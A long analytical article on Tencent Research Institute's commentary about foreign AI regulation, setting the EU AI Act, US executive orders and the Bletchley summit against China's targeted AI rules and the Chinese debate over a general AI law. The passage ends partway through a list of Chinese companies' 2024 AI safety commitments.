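# Tencent Research Institute's commentary on foreign AI regulation

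## The Institute, its authors and its ways of reporting foreign law

Tencent Research Institute (腾讯研究院) is the policy and social research arm of Tencent, the Chinese technology company that runs the messaging services WeChat and QQ. Since at least 2017, it has described for Chinese readers how other governments promote and regulate artificial intelligence. It began with the national AI strategies of the United States, Britain and Japan, and later covered the European Union's AI Act, American executive orders and the declarations of the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023. China has its own AI rules, which apply to both Tencent and the Institute's Chinese readers.

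### A research unit inside the company

Tencent has used the name Tencent Research Institute for both an engineering laboratory and a policy unit. It opened the laboratory around 2007, after an investment of more than 100 million yuan. The laboratory's six groups worked on storage, data analysis, multimedia, Chinese language processing, distributed networks and wireless technology. None worked on law or policy, so the laboratory's opening date does not show when the policy unit began. The policy unit was operating by 2015, when the lawyer Cao Jianfeng joined it.

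The Institute calls itself a "public strategy research unit of Tencent" in a description on the *Caict* page of Porchlight, a bookseller. It promises to draw on Tencent's products and "huge data asset", to bring outside experts together, and to promote the "healthy, orderly development of digital economy and society". Chinese government documents use the same language to describe what regulation should achieve.

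The Institute is closely tied to Tencent's management. Its dean, Si Xiao (司晓), who holds a doctorate in law, is a Tencent vice president. According to *Jason 个人信息* (2026), a short profile of him from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, he also oversees the company's industry analysis and policy research on the digital economy, platform governance and frontier technology.

The general public can follow the Institute on WeChat, where subscribers receive a weekly digest from its *Tech for Good*, a project on the social effects of technology that has run since 2017. Officials are more likely to read the articles that its dean, Si, has published in *Guangming Daily*, *Economic Daily* and *Study Times*, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Central Party School. Lawyers and academics meet the Institute at conferences. *【邀请函】2018第七届北大-斯坦福互联网法律与公共政策研讨会* (2018), the Institute's invitation of 21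 November, announced a one-day meeting on internet law in Shenzhen, hosted by Peking University and Stanford and sponsored by Tencent. The agenda roughly matched Tencent's own legal concerns: AI policy, governance and ethics, data protection, the protection of minors online, financial technology and unfair competition between internet companies.

### The people who write

Cao Jianfeng (曹建峰, in English Jeff Cao) was the Institute researcher whose work dealt most directly with foreign AI rules. He has a doctorate in law from the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing and was a research fellow at the Institute from 2015 to 2026, according to the Berggruen Institute's *Jianfeng Cao*. He is now an associate professor at Shenzhen University's law school. *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Fudan University report of July 2026 on the risks of superintelligence,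 lists him among its expert advisers under his new affiliation. Work he publishes under that affiliation is not Institute commentary, even when it repeats an argument he first made at Tencent.

His subjects include AI safety and governance, the ethics of technology, intellectual property and internet law, and ChinaFile also lists the regulation of self-driving vehicles. According to the Berggruen biography, he has led more than a dozen industry reports and was "principal translator or principal author" of several books. He has therefore both translated texts into Chinese and argued about what China should do.

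Cao and his former dean, Si, also publish as scholars. The World Economic Forum's *Jeff Jianfeng Cao* records that during his Tencent years Cao was a distinguished researcher at the East China University of Political Science and Law and a guest professor at the Shanghai University of Political Science and Law. The same profile lists his "contact with policy makers" as an asset. Si supervises doctoral students at Tsinghua University, sits on the council of the China Law Society and edits the journal *Internet Frontiers*. CNKI, China's main database of academic papers, counts each of them among its most-cited one percent of scholars. Those citations show that other academics read their work, but they are no evidence of independence from an employer. A reader who finds an article by Cao in a law journal has to check the affiliation line and its date to learn who employed him at the time.

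### Translation, summary, analysis

Commentary on foreign law comes in three forms. A translation puts all or part of the foreign text into Chinese. A summary restates its provisions in the writer's own words. An analysis evaluates the text and makes recommendations, usually to Chinese lawmakers or companies. The distinction matters because readers can check a translation or summary against the original, but a recommendation also needs a reason why a rule that suits the EU or the United States would suit China.

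Tencent Research Institute's *2017全球人工智能人才白皮书* (2017), a white paper on the world's AI workforce produced with the recruitment site BOSS Zhipin, opens with an early summary of the AI strategies of four countries. The chapter's headings include judgements: America's arrangements are complete and put it "a big step" ahead, China seeks to become a world centre, Britain wants to be the best place to develop and deploy AI, and Japan has a robot strategy and a plan for a "super-smart society". According to later headings, America has seven times as many universities in the field as China, whose degree programmes started late and remain weak. The comparison leaves out the European Union as a bloc, although the EU had adopted its general data protection law the year before. That is a natural choice for a paper about recruiting engineers, but it makes foreign policy look like a race and shows little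 of governments setting limits on companies.

The white paper changes form by its last part, where the two publishers discuss how China should build up its own AI workforce and use the foreign material from the opening chapter to measure what China lacks. Tencent Research Institute's later *因时制宜,面向未来* (2024), which the Institute posted on 29 November 2024 under "latest results", appears from its title to be an analysis from the start. It covers innovation in China's own mechanism for sending data across borders.

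Translation is a mostly neutral way to report the body of a statute, but a preface can influence how readers see it. Two university scholars, rather than Institute staff, translated the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. Zhu Yue of Tongji University published a Chinese version (2024) of the text that negotiators finished on 19 January 2024, before the European Parliament had voted. Ding Xiaodong, a law professor at Renmin University, later translated the final regulation of 13 June as *欧盟《人工智能法》译文全文* (2024). The articles give readers the same law in both versions, but the translators' notes differ. Ding apologised for possible errors and gave an address for corrections. Zhu warned of faulty numbering in the draft, but he also told readers in a preface that the law was extraordinarily important for AI and the whole digital economy worldwide.

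Abridgement gives an editor more discretion. After the Parliament's vote of 13 March 2024, a Peking University institute published a shortened translation of an essay by Bertin Martens, a senior fellow at the Brussels think tank Bruegel. The web address of the English original contains the words "premature or precocious regulation". The subtitle of the Chinese version, *欧盟《人工智能法案》*, reverses the order and replaces "precocious" with a proverb about prudence, so that it reads roughly "mending the roof before the rain, or too early?" The editor's note then gives the Parliament's stated aims for the law in one sentence and, in the next, the essay's doubt about whether it will regulate AI effectively or stifle innovation. Even if every line of the translation is faithful, the editor chose a sceptical economist over, say, a consumer group, and decided which of his paragraphs to keep.

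Two months later, the Chinese law firm King & Wood Mallesons framed the same legislation differently. The preface to its *人工智能的法律探究* (2024) groups the EU Act with the Bletchley Declaration, a United Nations resolution and China's own Global AI Governance Initiative. The firm says all four stress safety risks and the catastrophe that could follow if people use AI without limits. The Peking University editor had asked whether Europe had overreached, while the law firm presented the Act as part of a worldwide agreement that included China. Institute commentary deserves the same scrutiny of which foreign text the writer picked, what the writer placed next to it, and what the writer tells readers in the introduction to look for.

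### The 2017 book

The Institute's largest early work on foreign AI policy is a 2017 book on how the world was dealing with AI, 《人工智能：国家人工智能战略行动抓手》, literally "Artificial Intelligence: A Lever for Action on the National AI Strategy". China's State Council released its national AI plan the same year, on 20 July according to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). The book's English edition, Tencent Research Institute's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), names four editing bodies. Three belong to Tencent: the Institute, the company's AI laboratory and its platform for outside developers. The fourth is the Internet Law Research Center of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The centre advises government departments, including Tencent's regulators, on legislation and policy.

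According to the contents list of *Artificial intelligence* (2021), more than half of its 32 chapters concern strategy, law, ethics or governance. The part on national strategies comes first of these, with chapters on top-level plans, capital, "Tangible Hands" (evidently the state's, in a play on Adam Smith's invisible one), "Kind AI" and the competition for talent. The next six chapters are on law and cover accountability, privacy, justice, the "Death of Authors", "Who Am I?" and ten trends in AI law. One of the ethics chapters is on "23 'Strong Regulations' for AI". The number almost certainly refers to the Asilomar principles, a voluntary list of 23 that researchers drew up at a conference in California in January 2017. If the chapter does report them, its title makes them sound binding, with only the quotation marks to suggest otherwise.

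In the opening chapter of *Artificial Intelligence*, the editors wrote that China's government and others regard AI as "a strategic force driving the future" and are drawing up national plans for it. They also reported on an online survey that the Institute ran in May and June 2017 through Tencent's questionnaire service, which received 2,968 responses. Of the respondents who considered themselves very knowledgeable about AI, 82.63 percent expected it to have a positive effect on society, compared with 59.30 percent of those with little understanding. The editors concluded that lack of understanding may lead people into an "ignorant fear" of the technology.

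The figures cannot establish that conclusion, because people who like AI may simply read more about it. More than half of the respondents worked in jobs with some connection to the field, and about nine in ten had a university degree. The editors conceded that the sample did not represent China as a whole. But the interpretation shows that they approached regulation with the view that the first remedy for public fear is to explain the technology better. According to the same chapter, trust also depends on accountable algorithms, obedience to the law and protection of personal privacy.

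The book found foreign readers early. Jeffrey Ding, a scholar of Chinese technology policy, told the McKinsey Global Institute that he began by translating chapters of this "500-page book" and emailing them to colleagues, and that the emails grew into a newsletter. He also cited the book in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, his study for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, as evidence against the belief that hardly anyone in China discussed AI ethics and safety. The publisher of the English edition marketed this Chinese handbook for national strategy as a book about China. Its advertised points include the "links between private enterprise and the government in China" and the state's plans to use AI for "controversial initiatives".

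### The rules at home, and Tencent's stake in them

When the book came out, China had a national plan for AI but no regulation specific to it. Principles came next. As MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* recounts, a state standards institute recommended three ethical considerations in 2018, and an expert group drafted eight principles for the Ministry of Science and Technology in 2019. Binding rules followed between 2021 and 2023, and a Chinese reader of later Institute commentary would have had three sets in mind:

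- **Recommendation algorithms.** Four agencies, among them the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued provisions on 31 December 2021 that took effect on 1 March 2022. Platforms must tell users that an algorithm selects what they see and let them switch personalised recommendations off.
- **Synthetic content.** Provisions of 25 November 2022, in force since 10 January 2023, cover "deep synthesis", meaning text, images, sound or video that software generates or alters. Providers must label material that could mislead the public.
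- **Generative AI.** The Cyberspace Administration published a draft in April 2023, and the interim measures took effect on 15 August. They make providers of chatbots and similar public services responsible for the content their systems produce and for the lawfulness of their training data.

Each of these rules regulates one kind of service, whereas the EU AI Act is a single law for AI in general. Chinese lawyers immediately compared the two approaches. Li and Gao (2023), in *欧盟 AI 法案立法观察*, a note from the law firm Han Kun, introduced the European bill to clients with reference to China's April draft, an American risk-management framework and a British white paper.

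All three sets of rules apply to Tencent. The company builds AI into WeChat, QQ and Tencent Video and uses it to target advertising, according to the business school IMD. By February 2023, Chinese authorities had forbidden Tencent and the payments company Ant Group to integrate ChatGPT into their platforms. Tencent unveiled its own large language model, Hunyuan, in September 2023, weeks after the generative AI measures took effect.

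The Institute belongs to a company that these rules regulate, and it writes about regulation for an audience that includes the people who make the rules. Some of its web pages reflect both roles. On 21 January 2022, three weeks after the agencies issued the provisions on recommendation algorithms, the Institute published *腾讯发布国内首份可解释 AI 报告* (2022) on its site, a notice of a report on how to open the "black box" of algorithms. The headline named Tencent, not the Institute, as the report's publisher.

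Tencent's commercial interest in AI regulation does not make the Institute's commentary wrong, and that interest is hard to predict. Light rules save Tencent money, but a company of its size can meet labelling and disclosure duties that would strain a start-up, so it may also have commercial reasons to welcome some strict rules.

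## How the Institute read the EU AI Act, the US orders and the Bletchley summit

Between October 2023 and January 2024, President Biden signed an executive order on AI, Britain held the first international AI summit at Bletchley Park, and European negotiators finished the text of the AI Act. That January, the Institute published two texts on making large AI models safe: a research report in Chinese, written with several partners, and an essay in English by its dean, Si Xiao, and the researcher Cao Jianfeng.

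Si and Cao's essay takes up two pages of WFEO-CEIT's *Safety and Global Governance of Generative AI Report* (2024), a collection from a committee of the World Federation of Engineering Organizations and the Shenzhen Association for Science and Technology. The essay names no foreign law, order or summit, so it doesn't give the Institute's verdict on any of them. But it sets out what Si and Cao thought developers should do about risks that foreign governments were trying to regulate at the time. Comparing their advice with the foreign rules gives some idea of the Institute's priorities, though this is an inference that Si and Cao did not draw themselves.

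### The Institute's own answer: value alignment

Si and Cao discuss "value alignment", the problem of making a model's abilities and behaviour match human values, intentions and ethical principles. The main technique they describe is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers train an initial model, human trainers judge whether its answers are appropriate, and the developers turn those judgements into a reward signal. The developers then train the model further to favour answers that earn a high reward, and repeat the cycle. Si and Cao credit the method with reducing bias and harmful output.

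They acknowledged that it had weaknesses, since human judgement is slow to scale up, trainers bring their own preferences, and good answers today do not guarantee a well-behaved model in the long run. They wrote that researchers were therefore looking at ways for AI models to help human trainers judge answers, or to judge them alone. They also recommended filtering training data for harmful biases, building models whose decisions people can understand, and "red teaming", in which testers put dangerous or tricky questions to a model to find its faults before users do.

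All of this is work for engineers inside a company. Si and Cao mentioned "governance measures" but named no regulator, deadline or penalty. In the same chapter of the WFEO-CEIT collection, Michael Sellitto of the American developer Anthropic described a company policy that was also voluntary but more specific. It set capability levels at which stricter safeguards would apply. Anthropic also promised to pause work on a model if it could not reduce a significant risk, whereas Si and Cao gave no condition under which a developer should stop.

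The collection's editors state that each essay expresses only its authors' views, so Si and Cao's essay is not a formal position of the Institute. But they signed it with their Institute titles, which makes it good evidence of what the Institute's leadership thought.

The longer text, the *Large Model Safety and Ethics Research Report 2024* (《大模型安全与伦理研究报告2024》), came out at the end of January. According to ChinAI's *Tencent Research Institute releases Large Model Security & Ethics Report* (2024), the Institute wrote it with a school of Tsinghua University, a laboratory at Zhejiang University, and Tencent's own Hunyuan model unit and Zhuque lab. The report was therefore partly a large-model developer's account of how to make such models safe.

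English translations of the report's title differ because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". The report covered both. *Tencent Report*, a short news summary by Anderson (2024), described advice on protecting a model's source code and servers, and on guarding the web pages, apps and interfaces that attackers can reach after launch. For value alignment, it listed nearly the same methods as Si and Cao's essay: human feedback, scalable supervision, intervention in the training data and explainable AI. Jeffrey Ding, who writes ChinAI, highlighted value alignment in the title of his second issue on the report, *Tencent Res. Institute Tackles Value Alignment in Large Model Security & Ethics* (Ding, 2024).

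The report did use foreign material. In ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, Ding recalled that it had highlighted the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's list of ten critical vulnerabilities in large language models. He made the connection because a later report from CAICT, the ministry think tank that helped edit the Institute's 2017 book, cited the same list. Ding offered CAICT's citations as evidence that Chinese scholars and policymakers follow foreign work closely. But the list is advice for engineers and has no legal force. Anderson's summary mentions governments only alongside industry and academia, as one of the groups that should keep studying the problem.

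### The EU: duties that depend on risk

The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI by how much harm they could do. It bans a few outright, including scoring people by their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, and inferring employees' emotions at work. High-risk systems are the next tier, and include AI in products such as medical devices and lifts, and AI used in eight sensitive areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing. Their developers must manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of data, keep logs and technical documents, and allow for human oversight. Some other systems, such as chatbots and deepfake generators, are subject to disclosure rules. Most remaining uses have no compulsory requirements.

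The original draft of April 2021 relied on this sorting by use. Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026) recounts that the rise of systems like ChatGPT during the negotiations made it impossible to ignore models that developers can build into almost any product. Bruegel economist Bertin Martens saw the same difficulty. He regarded the Act as essentially a product-safety regulation, and nobody can assess every risk of a product with nearly unlimited uses.

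The legislators responded by creating separate duties for general-purpose AI models, which apply whatever the models are later used for. Developers must document the model, inform companies that build on it, adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. If training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations), the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must then evaluate the model, test it adversarially, reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack.

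Si and Cao's advice comes closest to this part of the Act. They too wanted to make a model safe before anyone knows all its uses, and their red teaming is the adversarial testing the EU requires of the largest models. They had no equivalent of the high-risk list, and they don't suggest in their essay that a model needs stricter safeguards when an employer uses it to reject applicants than when a student uses it to draft a letter.

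The two approaches also differ on training data. Si and Cao wanted developers to record and filter it to remove bias, but didn't mention publishing a summary of it or respecting copyright. The omission is surprising because Si was president of the Shenzhen Copyright Association at the time. It may only reflect the essay's length, but copyright is also where an AI developer's interests conflict most directly with those of other businesses.

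In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the EU AI Act's high-risk duties because the technical standards and guidance that companies needed were late. It also wanted to reduce paperwork for European businesses, amid worries about the continent's competitiveness. It proposed starting the duties when the standards were ready, with a delay of at most 16 months. According to Fudan University, both the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, preferred fixed dates. The resulting amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has been in force since July 2026. High-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027 for AI in regulated products.

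The duties for general-purpose models, the part of the Act closest to the Institute's interests, kept to their original timetable. They began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. The part for which Si and Cao had no equivalent was delayed by more than a year. This suggests that technical safety work on models was the more urgent subject for a Chinese developer with European ambitions, though it hardly proves Si and Cao right, since they predicted nothing.

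The record of the Omnibus is mixed, although it would be easy to present it to Chinese readers as an admission that Europe had regulated too early. Legislators kept a rule that the Commission had wanted to drop, which requires developers to register a system even when they conclude that its use, though on the sensitive list, is not high-risk. They also added bans on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or material depicting child sexual abuse. Fudan's researchers, writing before the final vote, called the emerging agreement a postponement combined with "a localized expansion of regulatory scope", which seems more accurate than calling it a retreat.

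### The United States: instructions that a president can withdraw

Unlike legislation such as the EU AI Act, a US executive order cannot regulate all public and private bodies. As the Washington think tank CEPA explained, it binds only the federal government's executive branch. *Executive Order 14110*, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, reached companies indirectly. It instructed the Commerce Department to require reports from them under the Defense Production Act, an existing law that gives the president powers over industry for national security.

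The reports were to cover the training and protection of the most powerful models and the results of red-team tests. Dougall and Ostrowski (2024), in *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?*, summarised this as a mandate for large developers and cloud providers to share their safety tests. Initially, developers of ordinary language models had to report only on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

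In Si and Cao's essay, red teaming helps the developer improve its model, and the findings can stay inside the company. Biden's order, by contrast, required developers to share their test results with the government. American officials wanted to know what the strongest models could do, even if they had no general power to stop a release.

Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, so Chinese summaries of the 2023 order no longer described current American policy. Fudan University's *The Boundaries of “Voluntary”* (2026) reports that Trump first told officials to remove rules that hindered innovation. In July 2025 the White House published an AI Action Plan with more than 90 measures to speed up innovation, build data centres and other infrastructure, and strengthen America's position abroad. Si and Cao's essay needed no correction because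 it had never mentioned the American order, but it also did not cover what any government might require.

The US government returned to safety testing in 2026, after frontier models became much better at finding and exploiting software flaws. Partners using Anthropic's unreleased Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in about a month. On 2 June 2026, Trump ordered agencies to design a secret test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

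The word "may" resulted from a political fight. According to press reports collected by Fudan University researchers, an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and Trump cancelled a planned signing in May because he feared for America's lead over China. The final order states that its section on frontier models authorises no compulsory licensing or approval. The Fudan researchers pointed out that the order leaves the consequences of refusing unclear.

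Biden's and Trump's orders differ on whether to use compulsion, but both assume that officials need to examine the strongest models themselves. The trigger for that scrutiny has changed from the amount of computation to a measured ability. The Institute's January 2024 report now looks somewhat dated, because its security advice, at least in Anderson's summary, was mainly about protecting models from attackers, while the 2026 order is largely about what attackers could do with the models.

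### Bletchley: promises between governments

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 is a political statement with no penalties or enforcement body. The EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed it, according to Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology. The signatories recognised that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They agreed to identify shared risks, build a common scientific understanding of them and develop their own policies according to risk. They also accepted that national approaches might differ, so China could sign without changing any of its rules.

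Tencent attended the Bletchley summit, along with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official list of participants, also includes the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Because the Institute belongs to Tencent, anything it wrote about the summit would be partly a participant's account.

Si and Cao's essay appeared two months later in the WFEO-CEIT collection, whose introduction refers directly to the Bletchley summit. The editors listed three events in chronological order: President Xi Jinping announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October, the UN Secretary-General formed an advisory body on AI on 26 October, and the summit opened on 1 November. This order also presents Britain's summit as one step in an international effort in which China had already made its own proposal.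 Si and Cao did not repeat the editors' framing.

The Institute shared some of the summit's concern about the future. It wrote that alignment matters for "superintelligent AI" as well as for current models, and described a "race between AI and time". Wei Tao, Ant Group's security chief, took a different view a few pages later, arguing that people should worry less about "evil" machines than about foolish human decisions that make machines foolish. However, the Institute gave the subject only one short paragraph and proposed only broader cooperation between disciplines, while several other contributors to the volume wanted international oversight or new institutions.

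The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists China among the governments taking part in the summit after Bletchley. It also lists the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Attendance shows that the parties were still talking, but it is weak evidence that any of them had changed its conduct.

### One chatbot under three kinds of rule

A Chinese company that trains a large model and offers a chatbot built on it to people in Europe must follow European Union law, even if it has no office there. Since August 2026, the chatbot has had to tell users that they are dealing with an AI. The text and images it generates must carry a mark that software can detect, although systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add one. The new bans on sexual images took effect that same day, so the company also needs safeguards against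 requests for them.

For the underlying model, the company must also prepare technical documents, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, and must normally appoint an EU representative before launch. If training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks, and must also test the model and report incidents. Fines for breaking the model rules can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Publishing the model under a free, open-source licence removes some of the paperwork, but the company still needs the copyright policy and the summary. Models with systemic risk do not qualify for this exemption.

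None of this makes the chatbot a high-risk system, but if the company sells a version for screening job applicants, the high-risk duties will apply from December 2027. An employer that uses the general chatbot for that purpose may become legally responsible as its provider. Wang Zhipeng and Qu Guangyi of East China University of Political Science and Law warned in their August 2026 guide to the EU AI Act for Chinese companies that contracts cannot override these legal roles. They found too little evidence to say that the EU would treat Chinese companies more harshly, but did not rule it out.

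Biden's order would have required an American company with the same chatbot to report to the government if training its model took more than 10²⁶ operations. Under the order of June 2026, the company can voluntarily ask officials whether the model's cyber abilities make it a covered frontier model and, if so, offer them early access. Most chatbots probably would not qualify, because the order covers only models with the most advanced cyber abilities.

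The Bletchley Declaration requires nothing of either company. Governments signed it, and it would affect a developer only if the developer's own government turned the promises into law.

A developer that followed all of Si and Cao's advice would train its chatbot on human feedback, filter the training data and pay people to attack the chatbot. That would cover much of the testing the EU expects of the largest models. The company would still have to tell users that they were talking to a machine, publish a summary of its training content and report serious incidents to EU regulators.

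## The lessons drawn for Chinese law and companies

In a May 2020 report on AI-generated media, the Institute advised governments not to rush into regulating it. It recommended a tolerant and prudent approach that would not obstruct useful applications or innovation. The report covered American and European bills as well as China's own rules, and the Institute used the foreign law to support its advice.

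### The advice to lawmakers

The advice came at a tense time for the industry. Sheehan (2024) writes in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* that a face-swapping app called Zao topped Apple's Chinese app store within days of launching in August 2019, and that critics soon warned about privacy and misinformation. That November, regulators banned the use of deep learning to create or spread fake news and required labels on falsified audio and video. Tencent, which had streaming platforms, a film studio and online games, had reason to worry that stricter rules would follow.

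The Institute objected to the word "deepfake" as a name for all AI-generated media, calling the usage "amateur and unscientific", and proposed "deep synthesis" (深度合成) instead. It described uses in entertainment, education and healthcare, but acknowledged the dangers of fraud, misinformation and election interference, and did not dispute that some regulation might be necessary. Even so, by Sheehan's account, it was confident that the technology would neither undermine truth nor endanger the world order, though nobody could have known that in 2020.

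The report came out eleven months before the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act and covered only one technology, so it cannot be read as a judgment on the Act or on whether China should have a general AI law.

### The case against copying the EU

Chinese scholars outside Tencent later applied similar reasoning to AI law as a whole. Pieced together from several of them, the argument runs as follows:

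1. A general law has to fix its categories before the technology has settled.
2. Strict duties slow an industry that is still catching up with America's.
3. China's existing laws and targeted rules already cover the main harms.
4. China should therefore regulate in small steps and revise its rules often, rather than copy the EU AI Act.

The 2020 report contains the concerns about haste and innovation, but not the comparison with a general law. The Institute also did not coin "agile governance", the name for the recommended alternative. Sinica Podcast's *Agile Governance* introduces Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University dean who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance, as one of the concept's architects in Chinese policymaking.

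In *人工智能立法*, an article on what China can learn from European AI legislation, Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024) of Chongqing University of Posts and Telecommunications warn that a general law may be outdated on release. A self-driving car, for example, may deserve a high-risk label today, but once the technology and the roads improve, the label could hold back a product that has become fairly safe. They still want a general law, but one that contains only rules common to all AI, with separate rules for fields such as medicine, finance and transport. If that design works, lawmakers can respond to rapid technical change by keeping the general law short instead of doing without one.

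Narrow rules can become outdated too. Chinese regulators signed the deep synthesis provisions five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The provisions technically covered software that generates text, but according to Sheehan, regulators did not anticipate how powerful or popular these systems would become. They then produced new rules within eight months, a speed that defenders of small steps can fairly cite. Yao Xu of Fudan University, interviewed in the university's *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026), expects later adjustments to the EU's law to be "extremely difficult", though Europe has since managed to postpone its high-risk duties.

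Xu Wei and Zhang Limei argue that strict AI rules in Europe mainly restrain foreign suppliers, because Europe buys most of its AI from abroad, while in China such rules would restrain domestic developers trying to catch up with the United States. They also say China's home market is too small to support strong regulation. The claim is surprising for a country of 1.4 billion people, and they give no figures to support it.

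China's own record weakens this argument, because strict checks before release evidently did not stop its AI industry from growing. Providers of public AI services whose algorithms could sway opinion or mobilise people must file them in a government registry. After ChatGPT, regulators began to treat the registry more like a licensing system, withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Under a draft standard of October 2023, less than 4 percent of the content in each training dataset could be objectionable, and a model had to give acceptable answers to more than 90 percent of sensitive prompts. While this system was in place, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released one of the world's best open models in January 2025, and nearly 800 models had completed the filing process by the spring of 2026.

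The reply is that a count of successful models leaves out those that companies delayed or never built. China's checks also focus on content, so they give little indication of what European-style documentation and risk management would cost. Both points are reasonable, but they don't prove the claim about cost. Yao rejects the choice between regulation and innovation, and argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty.

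China has separate rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. The scholars Xu Wei and Zhang Limei object that these rules do not address AI as a whole systematically. They consider the existing risk grades too crude to apply consistently, and complain that agencies may compete for authority over some problems and pass others between them. The rules also apply only within China, so they want a new law to cover foreign AI activity that harms Chinese interests.

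However, regulators have shown that they can extend a targeted rule to cover a new harm. In September 2020, a magazine exposé described how delivery apps' algorithms pushed riders into running red lights. Within a year, a draft rule on recommendation algorithms included protections for workers whose schedules and pay are set by algorithms. But it took a viral article and a public outcry to prompt this change. Regulators may take much longer to address less visible harms, such as a hiring system that rejects older applicants.

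In *人工智能软法治理的优化进路*, Zeng Xiong, Liang Zheng and Zhang Hui (2024) discuss "soft law", meaning guidelines, standards and pledges that no court enforces. They value its flexibility but find that it binds weakly and that nobody checks whether companies follow it. They recommend combining it with binding law. Most of China's targeted rules are already binding, so their criticism applies mainly to agile governance that relies on companies to regulate themselves.

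The first three claims are therefore a stronger argument for frequent revision than for rejecting a general law. They also do not rule out borrowing from Europe. Yao opposes a "comprehensive, all-encompassing law" but thinks the EU's sorting of AI by risk is worth trying.

### Chinese scholars disagree about the order

Much of the Chinese debate concerns whether a unified AI law should come before or after laws for particular fields. Ding Xiaodong of Renmin University wants the specific laws first and would consider a unified one later. Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law has argued for a unified law and helped draft a model for one. The editors who introduced the symposium *人工智能法* (Yang Jianjun, Zhang Linghan and colleagues, 2024) called faster AI legislation the mainstream academic view, but noted considerable dispute about its aims and contents.

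Zhang Linghan also defends China's small rules in *Progressive AI regulation* (2026). She describes them as "small, fast and targeted" and praises regulators for responding to concrete problems as they appear. But, consistent with her earlier position, she presents them as a stage on the way to a more comprehensive AI law, so praise for agile governance does not necessarily imply opposition to a general law.

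Others are suspicious of Europe's motives or of regulation driven by fear. *欧盟人工智能监管体制研究报告* (2026), a Shanghai International Studies University report for companies going abroad, reads EU policy partly as an attempt to limit the expansion of AI giants and secure "digital sovereignty". *中国人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, criticises calls for early, strict and comprehensive regulation for treating different risks as if they would all arrive together. It argues that the law should match AI's abilities to the tasks people give it.

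### What China has done since 2023

China still has no unified AI law, and its lawmakers have moved back and forth on whether to draft one. The State Council's legislative plan for 2023 listed a draft AI law for future submission to the legislature. The legislature's programme left it out that September, and the State Council listed it again in May 2024. By March 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the legislature's standing committee was promising only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI. In April 2026, MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) reported that a legislative official had again signalled a tailored approach.

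Meanwhile, China has continued to introduce targeted rules. In 2025, regulators issued detailed measures and national standards for labelling AI-generated content. In 2026, the government launched a pilot programme for AI ethics review in provincial-level regions that have national AI pilot zones (China Daily, 2026).

The Cyberspace Administration and five other departments also issued interim measures on "anthropomorphic" AI, in force since 15 July 2026. These cover systems that imitate human communication, such as virtual companions and digital personas. In Zhang Linghan's summary of the main duties, providers must make clear to users that they are dealing with an AI, give extra protection to vulnerable groups such as children and the elderly, and present AI as an assistive tool rather than a substitute for human relationships.

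These measures complicate the argument for targeted rules as a lighter form of regulation. The EU AI Act also requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, and it bans systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities. But the Chinese measures deal directly with companionship, including the risk of emotional dependence. A company offering an AI companion could therefore face closer regulation of its product's main appeal in China than in the EU.

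They also fit poorly with Zhang Linghan's claim that China responds to observable risks "rather than hypothetical future scenarios". She writes that users of human-like AI "may" develop dependency and that it could "potentially" isolate them. These are sensible reasons for precaution, but defenders of small steps usually criticise the European approach for being precautionary. The number of laws is a poor guide to how much they demand. CEPA's *China Walks Perilous AI Tightrope* notes that observers often call China's AI rules stringent even though the country has avoided a broad law like Europe's.

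### What companies should do, and what Tencent promised

The Institute's advice to companies was mostly technical. Its 2020 report discussed the industry's attempts to regulate itself and tools for detecting synthetic media. In 2024, Si and Cao added data filtering, red teaming and training on human feedback. This complements the advice to lawmakers, since regulators can more easily justify patience if companies are already testing their products. It also leaves companies to decide whether they have tested enough.

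Tencent has since made promises of its own. In December 2024, it was one of 17 Chinese companies to sign the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024); the signatory was its subsidiary Shenzhen Tencent Computer Systems. The companies promised to:

- name a leader responsible for AI safety and set up specialist teams;
- have red-team experts test models before release or update;
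- protect training data from tampering and users' data from unauthorised access;
- test their infrastructure for weaknesses and prepare for security incidents;
- tell the public about a model's abilities, limits and risks;
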